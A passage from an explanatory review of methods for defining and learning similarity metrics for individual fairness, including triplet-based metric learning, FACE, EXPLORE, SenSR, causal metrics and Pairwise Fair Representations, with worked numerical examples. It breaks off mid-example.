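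This approach depends heavily on the assumption that a computer can learn these predictors. Two college applicants may each have missed a year of school, one through illness and the other through suspension. If the record shows only the missing year, no predictor can reproduce the judgement of an arbiter who asked for the reason. Ilvento considers such a failure useful because it may mean that people should keep making the decision, and calls automation in sensitive settings "a privilege and not a right". The paper is entirely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how often the predictors would succeed.

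### Learning from answers with mistakes

Olson and colleagues dropped the real-valued queries altogether and allowed experts to make mistakes. In exchange, they made strong assumptions about the metric and about how experts err.

The method assumes a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K has low rank, so only a few combinations of features matter. With 20 features and a rank of 3, three coordinates describe each person. The method has to find the 20-by-3 matrix A that produces these coordinates, where K = AAᵀ. A has 60 entries, but rotating the three coordinates changes no distance, which leaves 57 unknown quantities. An unrestricted K would have 210.

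For the answers they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The probability that an expert judges Ana more similar to Ben than to Carla is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d(Ana, Carla)² − d(Ana, Ben)²))).

If Ben and Carla are equally far from Ana, the expert picks each with probability ½. As the gap between the squared distances widens, the expert becomes more likely to pick the closer person.

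To fit A to a set of answers, the method minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−g)). Here g is the squared distance to the person the expert rejected minus the squared distance to the person the expert chose, both calculated with the current A. The usual technique is gradient descent, which adjusts A in small steps. But the loss is not bowl-shaped, so a bad starting point might lead to a poor answer or very slow progress. Olson and colleagues prove that the loss behaves well near the true A, then construct a starting point in that region.

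They begin with one person, say Ana, and treat the triplet answers about her as a tournament in which the person further from Ana wins. An existing algorithm called Rank Centrality turns the results into a random walk that visits frequent winners more often. The logarithm of how often it visits someone estimates that person's squared distance from Ana, plus an unknown constant. Repeating this for everyone gives a full table of estimated squared distances. Centring the table removes the constants, and an eigenvector calculation then extracts a first estimate of A. (This is called a spectral start, after the mathematical term for a matrix's set of eigenvalues.)

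Their main theorem bounds the error in the final estimate K̂ after T steps of gradient descent with n people:

‖K̂ − K‖ ≲ e^(−T) + 1/n.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". More steps quickly reduce the first term, but only more people reduce the second. The e^(−T) is best read as exponential decay in the error, because in the proof the error shrinks by some unspecified factor at each step.

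The theorem assumes that people are drawn independently from one population, that extreme feature values are rare, and that distances between people aren't all nearly the same. It also treats the number of features as fixed and requires answers to a constant fraction of all possible triplets. Normally distributed features satisfy the conditions on the population.

Even a small error in K can cause a large error in the distance between a particular pair. With 20 standardised features, two random people are typically about 6 apart in straight-line distance. Suppose they differ only in ways that don't matter for the task, so their true distance is 0. An error of 0.01 in K can raise their squared distance to 0.01 × 36 = 0.36, and their distance to 0.6. With L = 1, a bank could then give two people who deserve identical chances of a loan chances that differ by 60 percentage points. Ilvento's submetric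 is designed to exclude such overestimates, but this estimator can err in either direction.

### Tests with simulated experts

Olson and colleagues tested the method on sets of 120 people with 20 features each. Some sets were synthetic, and others used real records of employment, credit card defaults, diabetes and crime, reduced to 20 components. For each set, a computer generated a random "true" metric of rank 3 and simulated the experts' answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The estimate always approached the true metric within 200 steps. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold for human judgements, because all the answers were simulated.

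They then used the SenSeI method to train a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric, and measured its fairness under both the estimated and the true metric. One measure is the largest value of D/d over all pairs, which is the smallest L for which the network satisfies the Lipschitz condition. To compute the other, ζ, they took each person and searched for a similar hypothetical person on whom the network does much worse. They divided the loss on the hypothetical person by the loss on the real one and averaged these ratios, so a value near 1 is good.

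| Dataset | Largest D/d, estimated metric | Largest D/d, true metric | ζ, estimated | ζ, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, very uneven spread | 25.1 | 26.7 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Synthetic, mildly correlated | 13.6 | 26.1 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| Credit card default | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.003 |
| Moved home in the past year | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Crime by community | 6.2 | 5.9 | 1.110 | 1.183 |

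The values of ζ under the two metrics differ by less than 1%, except on the crime data, where they differ by about 6%. Olson and colleagues conclude that fairness under the estimated metric carries over to the true one. This appears to hold on average, but they report no results for a network trained without the fairness method, so it isn't clear how much of the good score comes from the learned metric.

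The largest ratios are less reassuring. On some synthetic data, the network satisfies the Lipschitz condition only with an L of about 25, even under the metric used to train it. If D is a difference in probability, it can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 25 means that two people at most 0.04 apart received predictions that differed by 25 times the distance between them. Olson and colleagues prefer ζ because the largest ratio depends on a single pair, and a tiny error in a small distance can change it greatly. That is a sound statistical reason, but the Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair, and an average can't show whether it does.

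It is also hard to tell how bad a ratio of 25 is. The simulation generated the true metric at random, so the metric's units have no meaning elsewhere, and no regulator had specified what L should be.

### How many answers the method needs

With 100 people, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered triplets. The theorem requires answers to a constant fraction of them. The experiments, with 120 people, sampled each triplet with probability ½ and used about 840,000 simulated answers. At the same rate, 100 people would require about 485,000 answers. At ten seconds each, these would take one expert around 1,350 hours, or 34 working weeks.

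(Asking whether Ana is closer to Ben or to Carla is the same as asking whether she is closer to Carla or to Ben, so there are only 485,100 distinct questions for 100 people. The sampling scheme counts the two orders separately and therefore asks some questions twice.)

The number of judgements needed also grows with the cube of the population. For 1,000 people there are nearly a billion ordered triplets, so sampling 1% of them would require about 10 million answers. Ilvento's algorithm sorts 1,000 people by their distance from one representative with about 10,000 triplet queries, but it gives much less information about the distances between them.

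The experiments used 840,000 answers to estimate 57 quantities, which is probably far more than the problem requires. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) studies the related task of placing items in space using only comparisons of distances. It proves that a number of comparisons growing only slightly faster than the number of items can be enough, if the interviewer chooses them well and every answer is correct. Olson and colleagues' starting point needs dense data because it first estimates the distance between every pair. A learned metric applies to any new person with the same recorded features, so a panel would only have to question a sample of the population.

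### What triplet answers cannot determine

Doubling every distance doubles every cap in the Lipschitz condition but preserves the order of similarity. Error-free triplet answers therefore stay the same, so no number of them can determine the metric's scale.

Triplets can determine the ratios between distances, even though the arbiter never gives a number. Suppose many applicants differ only in the share of their income they spend on debt, and the arbiter judges similarity by the difference in that share. Somewhere between Ana and Ben is an applicant who is equally similar to both. Triplet queries can locate this midpoint, then the midpoint of each half, and so on, until we can measure other distances as fractions of the distance from Ana to Ben. We can then tell that one pair is twice as far apart as another, but we still don't know the distance from Ana to Ben itself.

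Arias-Castro proved a general version of this. If the items are points in ordinary space and fill a connected region ever more densely, correct answers to all triplets determine their positions up to a similarity transformation, which can move, rotate, reflect or rescale the whole arrangement. Only rescaling changes distances, so scale is the only ambiguity that matters for fairness. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) emphasise that this holds only in the limit of many items. With a finite number, points can shift slightly without changing any answer.

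They also show that triplets leave no ambiguity of scale if the points lie on a sphere of radius 1. The unit comes from the assumed radius, not from any extra information in the answers.

The straight-line assumption is just as important, because triplets reveal relative distances only if we already know what form the distance takes. Suppose the arbiter's sense of difference is the square root of the difference in debt share. She then sees shares 0.04 apart as 0.2 apart, and shares 0.16 apart as 0.4 apart. Her triplet answers stay the same, because taking square roots preserves order. On the ruler, the second pair is four times as far apart as the first, but the arbiter sees it as only twice as far apart. Her distances still obey the triangle inequality, so that requirement doesn't rule them out.

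A more flexible metric can fit the answers better, but even one that predicts every answer correctly can have the wrong scale. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends learning from triplets to non-linear metrics, using a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). These metrics can account for interactions between features, so they could make the uneven adjustment to a group's test scores that a Mahalanobis distance cannot. But the paper's stated goal is to predict triplet answers as well as possible, and its guarantees concern that goal, so they don't ensure that the scale is right.

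#### Where the Bradley–Terry scale comes from

Olson and colleagues' theorem nevertheless recovers K itself, including its scale. The extra information comes from how often the experts make mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, experts pick the closer person 73% of the time when the squared-distance gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Doubling every distance quadruples the gaps, which changes these rates.

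| Gap in squared distance | Experts who pick the closer person | The same after doubling every distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | over 99.9% |

*Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) assumes a known formula linking distances to the probability of each answer. It seeks to recover the points, including their scale, up to rotation and reflection.

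The scale of the learned metric therefore measures how decisively experts answer. This is inferred from the model's formula; Olson and colleagues did not test it. Suppose two panels rank everyone's similarity in the same way, but on a typical question 73% of the first panel and 88% of the second choose the closer person. If this pattern holds throughout, the second panel's squared distances will be twice as large and its distances 1.41 times as large. With the same L, the limit on how differently a bank may treat two people would be 41% higher just because the panel was more decisive. The fairness condition would also loosen if the experts were better trained and tighten if they were tired.

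The method would fail if every expert answer agreed with some metric. Scaling up that metric would make the answers more probable under the model, so the loss would keep falling as the distances grew and never reach a minimum. A single expert who always gives the same answer to the same question causes a similar problem, because repeating the question would not show how close the comparison was.

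The formula also has a hidden constant, β, which multiplies the gap and represents the experts' decisiveness. Doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling K, so no set of answers can separate the two. Olson and colleagues set β = 1, which fixes the units of the metric by convention. Their simulations recover the correct scale because the simulated experts also use β = 1.

For a bank, this means nobody can choose a sensible L before seeing the learned metric, and someone must also supply at least one numerical judgement. Suppose the first panel's metric puts Ana and Ben 1.00 apart, and a regulator decides that their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. L is then 0.05. The second panel's metric puts them 1.41 apart, so the same decision gives an L of about 0.035, and the two metrics then allow the same gap for every pair. If the metric has the right form, one such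 judgement is enough to calibrate everyone's distances. Judgements on a few more pairs would help check the form by testing whether the caps it predicts look reasonable.

A single L can't correct for experts who are more decisive about some people than others. If a panel knows one profession well, it may answer questions about that profession more consistently, and the model may then assign larger distances between people in that profession because of that consistency. The caps within that profession would be too loose relative to the rest. Ilvento's real-valued queries avoid this problem because they ask for distances directly, but they require an arbiter who can answer them.

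### Using a few numbers without recovering the metric

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) shows how much protection a bank can provide if it needs some numerical distances but has only a small sample of them. The method makes no assumption about the form of the metric. A panel of experts gives distances for a random sample of pairs, and individual answers may be wrong as long as they are right on average.

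Such a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair, because it says nothing certain about most of them. Kim and colleagues therefore protect sets of pairs. One set might pair self-employed applicants who have no debt with salaried applicants who have no debt. For every set S in a large collection C, they require that

average over S of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average over S of d(x, x′) + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. They call this metric multifairness.

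The choice of sets determines how strong the protection is. If the sets only cover comparisons between whole racial groups, and one group has better credit on average, a lender could treat everyone in that group better than even the most qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore want many overlapping sets, such as all those that a short list of conditions can define.

Their algorithm improves a decision rule in small steps. At each step, it checks whether any set clearly violates its limit. If so, it adjusts the rule to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it adjusts the rule to improve predictions. The final rule is the average of the versions that showed no clear violation.

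The number of distances it needs grows with

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets, γ is the smallest share of pairs that any set contains, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million sets, γ = δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this comes to about 34,000 distances, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With a trillion sets it is about 61,000. The population can be any size. Kim and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic growth is essentially unavoidable for any rule that is much more useful than one made without distances. Searching a huge collection for violations can be slow, however, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method works for every collection.

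The guarantee for individuals is weak at these settings. Kim and colleagues express predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 5 percentage points. If the pairs in a set are 0.02 apart on average, their predictions can differ by up to 0.12 on average. At least three quarters of the pairs therefore have predictions that differ by no more than 0.48, or 24 percentage points. The rest can differ by more, and nobody knows which pairs they are. Halving τ would tighten the bound but quadruple the number of distances needed.

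This method needs far more numbers than Ilvento's, but it tolerates random errors in them and requires no learnable structure. It doesn't tolerate a consistent error of scale, because such errors don't average out. If the experts report half the true distance for every pair, every set gets a limit based on half the distance it should have, and if they report double, the limits are too loose. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct their scale.

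## Learning a metric from examples of comparable people

Triplet queries and numerical distances both require fine judgements from an arbiter. Mukherjee and colleagues ask for examples of people whom a model should treat alike, which are easier to provide. They call these people "comparable" instead of "similar" because they may differ a great deal in ways that don't matter for the task. They assume that in many applications people agree more than they disagree about what is fair. For instance, few would object if a program that screens CVs had to treat every first name the same way. A metric that captures the agreed cases can correct the biases people agree on, even if the hard cases stay unresolved.

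Both methods start from an existing embedding, such as the second-to-last layer of a neural network, and learn a Mahalanobis distance on it. Such layers tend to turn complicated patterns in the raw data into linear ones, which a single matrix can handle.

### FACE: removing the directions that shouldn't count

FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) learns from groups of comparable people. It assumes that each person's embedding φ has three parts:

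φ = A u + B v + noise.

Here u lists the person's sensitive attributes, v lists the attributes that matter for the task, and the matrices A and B turn them into coordinates. Nobody observes u or v directly. But members of a comparable group have nearly the same v, so subtracting the group's average from each member cancels most of the relevant part and leaves mainly A u. FACE pools what is left from all the groups and finds the few directions in which it varies most. It treats these as the sensitive directions and projects them out, which means that differences along them no longer count towards the distance:

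M = I − QQᵀ.

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the sensitive directions. I is the identity matrix, which by itself would give Euclidean distance. The developer decides how many directions to remove.

Suppose a college records how many advanced classes each applicant's school offered, and the applicant's test score in hundreds of points. A panel judges three applicants comparable: one who scored 500 at a school with no advanced classes, one who scored 600 at a school with two, and one who scored 700 at a school with four. Subtracting their average leaves (−2, −1), (0, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on one line. FACE removes the direction of that line, so each class at the school offsets 50 points. The resulting M has 0.2 and 0.8 on its diagonal and −0.4 elsewhere. With the square root included, it gives these distances:

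| Pair of applicants | Euclidean distance | FACE distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with no classes, 700 with four | 4.47 | 0 |
| 600 with no classes, 600 with four | 4.00 | 1.79 |
| 600 and 700, both with no classes | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The second row resembles the earlier case of two students who both scored 600 after very different schooling. Under FACE, the distance between them is the same as between two applicants from the same school whose scores differ by 200 points. The college may therefore favour the applicant who had no advanced classes, which a distance based on scores alone would not allow.

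#### Errors that more data can't fix

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error in M is at most the sum of a sampling term and a bias term. The sampling term is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and is larger for embeddings with more dimensions. The bias term does not depend on n. It arises when people in a "comparable" group also differ in ways that matter.

The bias term is 1/(r − 1), where r is the variation along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the strongest variation from everything else, including noise. The term is 0.1 when r is 11 and 1 when r is 2. Two matrices of this kind can never differ by more than 1 on the measure the theorem uses, so the guarantee is useful only if sensitive variation within the groups is clearly larger than other variation.

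Suppose the college's panel is less careful and puts six applicants in one group. The two from schools with no advanced classes scored 400 and 600, the two from schools with two such classes scored 500 and 700, and the two from schools with four scored 600 and 800. Under FACE, each class now counts for about 69 points instead of 50, and the distance between the first pair in the table is 0.63 instead of 0. Adding a thousand more groups with the same spread would not correct these errors.

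### EXPLORE: learning from yes-or-no answers

EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) learns from pairs of people that someone has marked as comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the answer "comparable" is

P = 2σ(−d) = 2 / (1 + eᵈ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The 2 makes the probability equal to 1 for a pair at distance 0.

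| Squared distance d | Probability of "comparable" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 9% |

EXPLORE then searches for the matrix M that makes the recorded answers most probable, a technique called maximum likelihood. It changes M in small steps, and after each step it moves M to the nearest positive semidefinite matrix, because a Mahalanobis distance requires a matrix of that kind. The likelihood has only one peak, so the search needs no special starting point, whereas Olson and colleagues' method for triplets does.

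The error in EXPLORE's estimate also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound has no bias term. However, the proof assumes that people's answers really follow the formula. (It also replaces the 2 with a slightly smaller number, so that even identical people have a small chance of the answer "not comparable".)

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply large, uniform groups, because a large group contains more information than separate pairs. They recommend EXPLORE when the judgements are noisy or people disagree about who is comparable.

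#### The scale EXPLORE sets

FACE only removes some directions from the embedding. The others keep their original weights, so FACE doesn't set their units or relative importance. EXPLORE adjusts all the weights, and its formula also sets the scale. If half of the pairs that are 100 points apart are labeled "comparable", the squared distance at 100 points must be about 1.1, and every other distance follows from that.

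This gives a regulator a practical way to choose the Lipschitz constant, L, by deciding how far apart two people's chances may be when half of a panel would call them comparable.

The scale is accurate only if the assumed curve is. Under the formula, a panel that splits evenly on pairs 100 points apart should call 86% of pairs comparable at 50 points and 2% at 200 points. A real panel's answers might change much more sharply or gradually, and no choice of M could then match them. The scale also depends on how strict the panel is. A panel that splits evenly at 50 points produces distances twice as large, so the same L allows a bank twice the difference in treatment.

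### One matrix for everyone

FACE and EXPLORE each apply a single matrix to the whole population, so the scale can't vary from person to person. In the earlier example of a bank that recorded income in millions of dollars, two lower earners were 0.02 apart and two millionaires 0.30 apart. Suppose a panel judges the millionaires comparable and the lower earners not. With income as the only feature, EXPLORE learns a single weight, which multiplies both squared gaps. The weight that best fits the two answers gives the lower earners a 99.7% chance of counting as comparable and the millionaires 44%, the reverse of the panel's judgement. Using the logarithm of income would help, but that choice is part of the embedding, which both methods take as given.

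*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) partly addresses the calibration problem by giving each community its own metric and its own tolerance ε. Two people in a community are comparable if they are at most 1 apart, and their scores may then differ by at most ε. Under the Lipschitz condition, the permitted gap would grow with distance, but Shah treats this as a further assumption that people's judgements about acceptable gaps don't establish. With a simple cut-off, only the boundary at 1 needs calibrating. However, these rules don't limit score differences between communities, so a bank could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

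Shah also works out how much more a decision-maker must change its scores when it doesn't know which metric is right. Suppose five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and comparable people's scores may differ by at most ε = 0.05. Under one candidate metric, the first person is comparable with the second and the third with the fourth. Under another, the second is comparable with the third and the fourth with the fifth. A bank that knows which metric applies can comply without moving any score by more than 0.1. A bank that must satisfy both metrics has to keep each person's score within 0.05 of the next, so it must move some scores by 0.4. With n people, the required change can be up to n − 1 times as large as it would be if the bank knew the metric. A few more answers about the right pairs can therefore spare the bank large changes.

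### The test on word associations

Mukherjee and colleagues tested FACE and EXPLORE in 2020 on word embeddings, which pick up stereotypes from the text used to build them. For FACE, they used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as the comparable group. For EXPLORE, they labeled 50,000 pairs of those names as comparable, and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as not comparable.

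They measured stereotypes with the word embedding association test. One version checks whether male names are closer than female names to career words, and female names closer than male names to family words, as measured by cosine similarity. It then reshuffles the names at random to see how often a difference that large occurs by chance. The table gives standardised effect sizes, with asterisks marking statistically significant associations.

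| Association | Original embedding | EXPLORE | FACE, 50 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.58* | 1.41* | 1.27* |
| European- or African-American names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.36* | 0.62* | 0.33 |
| Male or female names, with career or family | 1.69* | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Science or arts, with male or female terms | 1.05* | 0.65 | 0.30 |
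| Maths or arts, with male or female terms | 1.50* | 1.34* | 1.16* |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.00* | 0.60 | 1.16* |

With each method, five of the seven unwanted associations in the full set of tests were no longer significant. Both methods kept the three harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words. Two earlier debiasing methods left all seven unwanted associations significant.

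Some of these associations were not clearly removed, since EXPLORE's remaining effects of 0.60 and 0.65 only narrowly missed statistical significance. FACE's result also depended on the number of directions removed. Removing three directions eliminated four unwanted associations, removing ten eliminated three, and removing 50 eliminated five. The method provides no way to choose this number.

Both methods were trained to treat names as comparable, so the tests on names partly check whether that training worked. The change in the association between science and male terms is better evidence that the learned metric generalises. None of these tests checks the metric's scale, because multiplying every distance by ten would leave every cosine unchanged.

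### Training a model with a learned metric

A metric doesn't make a model fair until someone uses it in training. Mukherjee and colleagues used SenSR, a method from Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. It resembles an experiment in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. For each training example x with the correct answer y, SenSR searches for a hypothetical person x′ who is close to x under the metric but on whom the model does badly. It looks for the x′ that maximises

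loss(x′, y) − λ · d(x, x′)²,

then trains the model on these hard cases. The number λ is a price for moving away from the real person. SenSR adjusts it so that the average squared distance moved stays near a budget, ε. (This ε is a separate quantity from Shah's tolerance.)

Suppose a minority group is to the right of the majority on a chart, and horizontal position shouldn't matter. An ordinary model fits the majority and makes many mistakes on the minority. Horizontal moves add almost no distance under the metric, so the search keeps finding people on whom the model fails because of their horizontal position. Training on these people produces a model that ignores horizontal position.

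SenSR therefore doesn't enforce the Lipschitz condition for every pair. It compares the model's output for x′ with the correct answer for x. Because it limits the average loss, it can miss a violation that affects only a few people. SenSR has no L, but its budget ε also depends on the units of distance. If every distance doubles, ε must quadruple to allow the same comparisons.

#### Names and restaurants

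Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on a program that classifies words as positive or negative. An ordinary version rated European-American names much more positively than African-American ones, with a gap of 7.01 on the program's internal scale. The researchers learned 50 sensitive directions from a list of about 11,000 baby names, in much the way FACE does. Training with SenSR on the resulting metric reduced the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%.

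They also built a metric directly from the 94 names used in the test. This cut the gap further, to 0.11, but worked less well on an unrelated check. The program's ratings of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 1.11 with this metric, compared with 0.23 for the one learned from the longer list. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting". Any method based on agreed examples runs this risk, because a metric learned from a short list may protect little beyond that list.

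#### Income predictions

On the Adult income data, Mukherjee and colleagues combined SenSR with a metric from EXPLORE. They measured spouse consistency by making two copies of each person's record, one marked as a husband and the other as a wife, and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. For a similar measure, they varied gender and race.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency |
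|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| SenSR with a hand-built metric | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, gender included | 79.4% | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, gender left out | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.993 |

Changing "husband" to "wife" altered about 15% of the ordinary network's predictions, but only about 3% after training using SenSR with a metric learned by EXPLORE. Balanced accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Most of the improvement came from SenSR, since with a hand-built metric it reduced the share of altered predictions to about 7%. The learned metric improved on the hand-built one only when the model could use gender, which Mukherjee and colleagues advise against in income prediction.

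This experiment used a rule instead of human judgement to decide who was comparable. Two people counted as comparable if they had opposite genders and were on the same side of the $50,000 line, and as not comparable if they were on different sides. The model also had to predict which side of the line each person was on, so the metric inherits any unfairness in people's pay. Suppose a woman earns $45,000 and a man with the same job, education and hours earns $55,000. The labels mark them as not comparable, although the difference in pay may be the injustice that a fair metric should ignore. The experiment shows that SenSR can use a metric from EXPLORE, but it gives no evidence that people can supply the judgements of who is comparable.

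More recent work has not settled that question. Olson and colleagues tested a learned metric in 2026, but used simulated answers. Zhao and Ng cite Mukherjee and colleagues for the principle that similarity should be relevant to the task, but still use Euclidean distance.

### Do people agree on what to ignore?

FACE depends on people agreeing about which differences are irrelevant. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree when judging programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They showed 234 Americans 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with very similar criminal records. A model had classified one defendant in each pair as low-risk and the other as high-risk, and participants judged whether that difference was fair. In one pair, both defendants had 15 earlier arrests, but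 one had a single conviction and the other had two.

One set of participants saw only the criminal records, while the others also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. If showing a feature made people more willing to accept different predictions, that would suggest it made the pairs seem less alike. The share of "fair" answers was 54.0% with records alone, 55.9% with race, 58.5% with age and 54.2% with sex. None of the differences was statistically significant.

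Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that similarity should take age and sex into account but ignore race. They base this on participants' written reasons and legal arguments as well as the ratings. Participants mentioned age in 66 comments and used it to justify a "fair" answer in 62% of them, often because they thought a younger person has more time to reoffend. They mentioned race in only 13 comments, and in 11 of those they called the difference unfair and gave race no weight. This is weak evidence on race, since commenting was optional and people may hesitate to admit that race affected their judgement.

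The 54% for records alone is also a problem for the idea of agreed cases, because it means people often accepted opposite predictions for defendants whom a similarity function had picked out as nearly identical. We can't tell from the totals whether participants disagreed with each other or agreed that some pairs were less alike than the function implied. Either way, a close match on criminal records was not enough to establish that two defendants were comparable.

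### Deriving the distance from a causal model

Instead of collecting examples, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, derive the distance from a theory of how people's characteristics arise. A structural causal model is a list of equations, each of which calculates one characteristic from its causes and a background factor that nobody observes. Their example has gender G (1 for men and 0 for women), education E and income I:

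E = G + U_E
I = G + 2E + U_I.

U_E and U_I represent intrinsic talent for education and earning. For example, a man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 has a U_E of 0 and a U_I of −2. The standard distance adds the differences in education and income, and two people count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart.

If the man's educational talent were 0.05 higher, his education would be 1.05 and his income 1.10, because education also raises income. The standard distance from his original self would be 0.15, so a trivial change in talent would make him dissimilar. The original man's gender twin, a woman with the same background factors, would have an education of 0 and an income of −2. The standard distance between her and the original man is 4, even though their talents are identical.

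To avoid both results, Ehyaei and colleagues define a causally fair dissimilarity function. It must give a distance of 0 between a person and any twin who differs only in a sensitive attribute and its effects, and a small distance whenever the change in the non-sensitive background factors is small enough. For models of this type, they prove that the function can compute each person's background factors, discard the sensitive ones and measure the distance between the rest. In the example, the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.05 for the change in talent and from 4 to 0 for the twins.

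FACE could also learn to put twins at distance 0 if its comparable groups consisted of twins. It would remove the direction in which gender changes education by 1 and income by 3. But it would leave the other weights unchanged, so a unit of educational talent would count for 0.74 and a unit of earning talent for 0.43. A straight-line distance between the background factors counts both as 1. This equal weighting is also a choice, because the definition allows many distances between background factors. The causal model determines which differences to trace back to their source, but someone still has to decide how much each difference matters.

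#### What the method needs to know

The basic method requires knowing every equation in the model. It assumes that causes never run in a circle, that each background factor is added to the effects of the other causes, and that no hidden factor affects two characteristics. These are demanding assumptions for data about people. For example, if parents' wealth raises both education and income but nobody recorded it, its effects end up in the background factors and are counted as talent in the distance.

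Ehyaei and colleagues also allow for equations estimated from data, and prove that training still works if the estimated distance approaches the true one. But an earlier paper, *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023), argued that data alone, even experimental data, can't guarantee a correct metric when the causal model is unknown. It proposed learning from pairs that someone has labelled with a distance or marked as close, which again requires human judgement. It also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for assuming a known embedding and for not explaining how the sensitive directions relate to causes.

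Adopting this definition is also a moral choice. A lender who adopts it must give the man and his twin the same chance of a loan, even though her income is three units lower. This is reasonable if the lender wants to correct for the effects of gender on pay, but not if the metric is supposed to represent current ability to repay.

In their 2025 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues tested the approach on Adult, COMPAS and synthetic data. For Adult and COMPAS, they fitted linear causal equations. They then trained a simple classifier to do well on the worst-treated twin of each person and on people with slightly different background factors. For many linear models, their formulas replace SenSR's search for hard cases with a penalty on how strongly the model responds to those factors.

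They measured unfairness as the share of people for whom someone within a small distance gets the opposite decision. Across 100 runs, the causal method had a lower share than ordinary training and two other methods on every dataset, but it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. On the real datasets, however, the same fitted equations define who is close to whom in both training and this measure, so the results would not reveal a mistake in the equations.

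## Enforcing fairness without a numerical metric

A causal model, a panel's triplet answers or a set of comparable people can each produce a distance, but someone then has to put that distance on the right scale. Other researchers leave the distance out. They ask people who deserves equal treatment, or which decisions are unfair, and use the answers directly. (EXPLORE also starts from yes-or-no answers, but converts them into a distance.)

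Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, doubt that experts can say how similar two people are, but think experts can say who is equally deserving. For example, an experienced recruiter knows that successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful ones in machine learning. The recruiter can pair equally strong candidates from the two fields but would struggle to write a formula for this.

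### The fairness graph

Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR) stores such judgements in a fairness graph, a network that links people who are equally deserving. An expert can link two people directly or rate everyone, in which case people with the same rating are linked. When the groups are hard to compare, the expert ranks the people within each group and divides each ranking into quantiles, or equal-sized slices. PFR then links people from different groups who are in the same quantile, such as the top tenth of each field. Lahoti and colleagues argue that prejudice about groups is less likely to distort a ranking within one group than a comparison between two.

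PFR next gives each person a new list of numbers, z, which any ordinary prediction program can use in place of the original features. It chooses these lists to minimise

(1 − γ) Σᵢ Σⱼ X[i, j] ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σᵢ Σⱼ F[i, j] ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

F[i, j] is 1 if the fairness graph links people i and j, and 0 otherwise. X[i, j] measures how similar their recorded features are. It is exp(−distance²/t) if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The parameter t sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Both sums have the same form as InFoRM's bias, and γ divides the weight between them.

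The new lists are a linear function of the features, z = Vᵀx. The columns of V must be perpendicular unit vectors, which prevents PFR from mapping everyone to the same point. A standard eigenvector calculation finds the best V. V applies to anyone's features, so new applicants need no human judgement.

PFR therefore produces a Mahalanobis distance with M = VVᵀ, but nobody has to supply it, and no cap on outcomes depends on its units.

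#### Four researchers

Mia and Noah work in machine learning and have 8,000 and 4,000 citations. Petra and Quinn work on programming languages and have 3,000 and 1,000. Noah is closest to Petra by citation count, although she is the stronger candidate in her field and he is the weaker one in his. Splitting each field into a top and a bottom half instead matches Mia with Petra and Noah with Quinn.

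Suppose PFR maps each person's citations (in thousands) and field (1 for machine learning, 0 for programming languages) to a single number. With one nearest neighbour each, t = 4 and γ = 0.5, the best solution subtracts about 4,090 citations from each machine-learning researcher's count and then rescales all the counts equally. The last column gives the gaps before rescaling.

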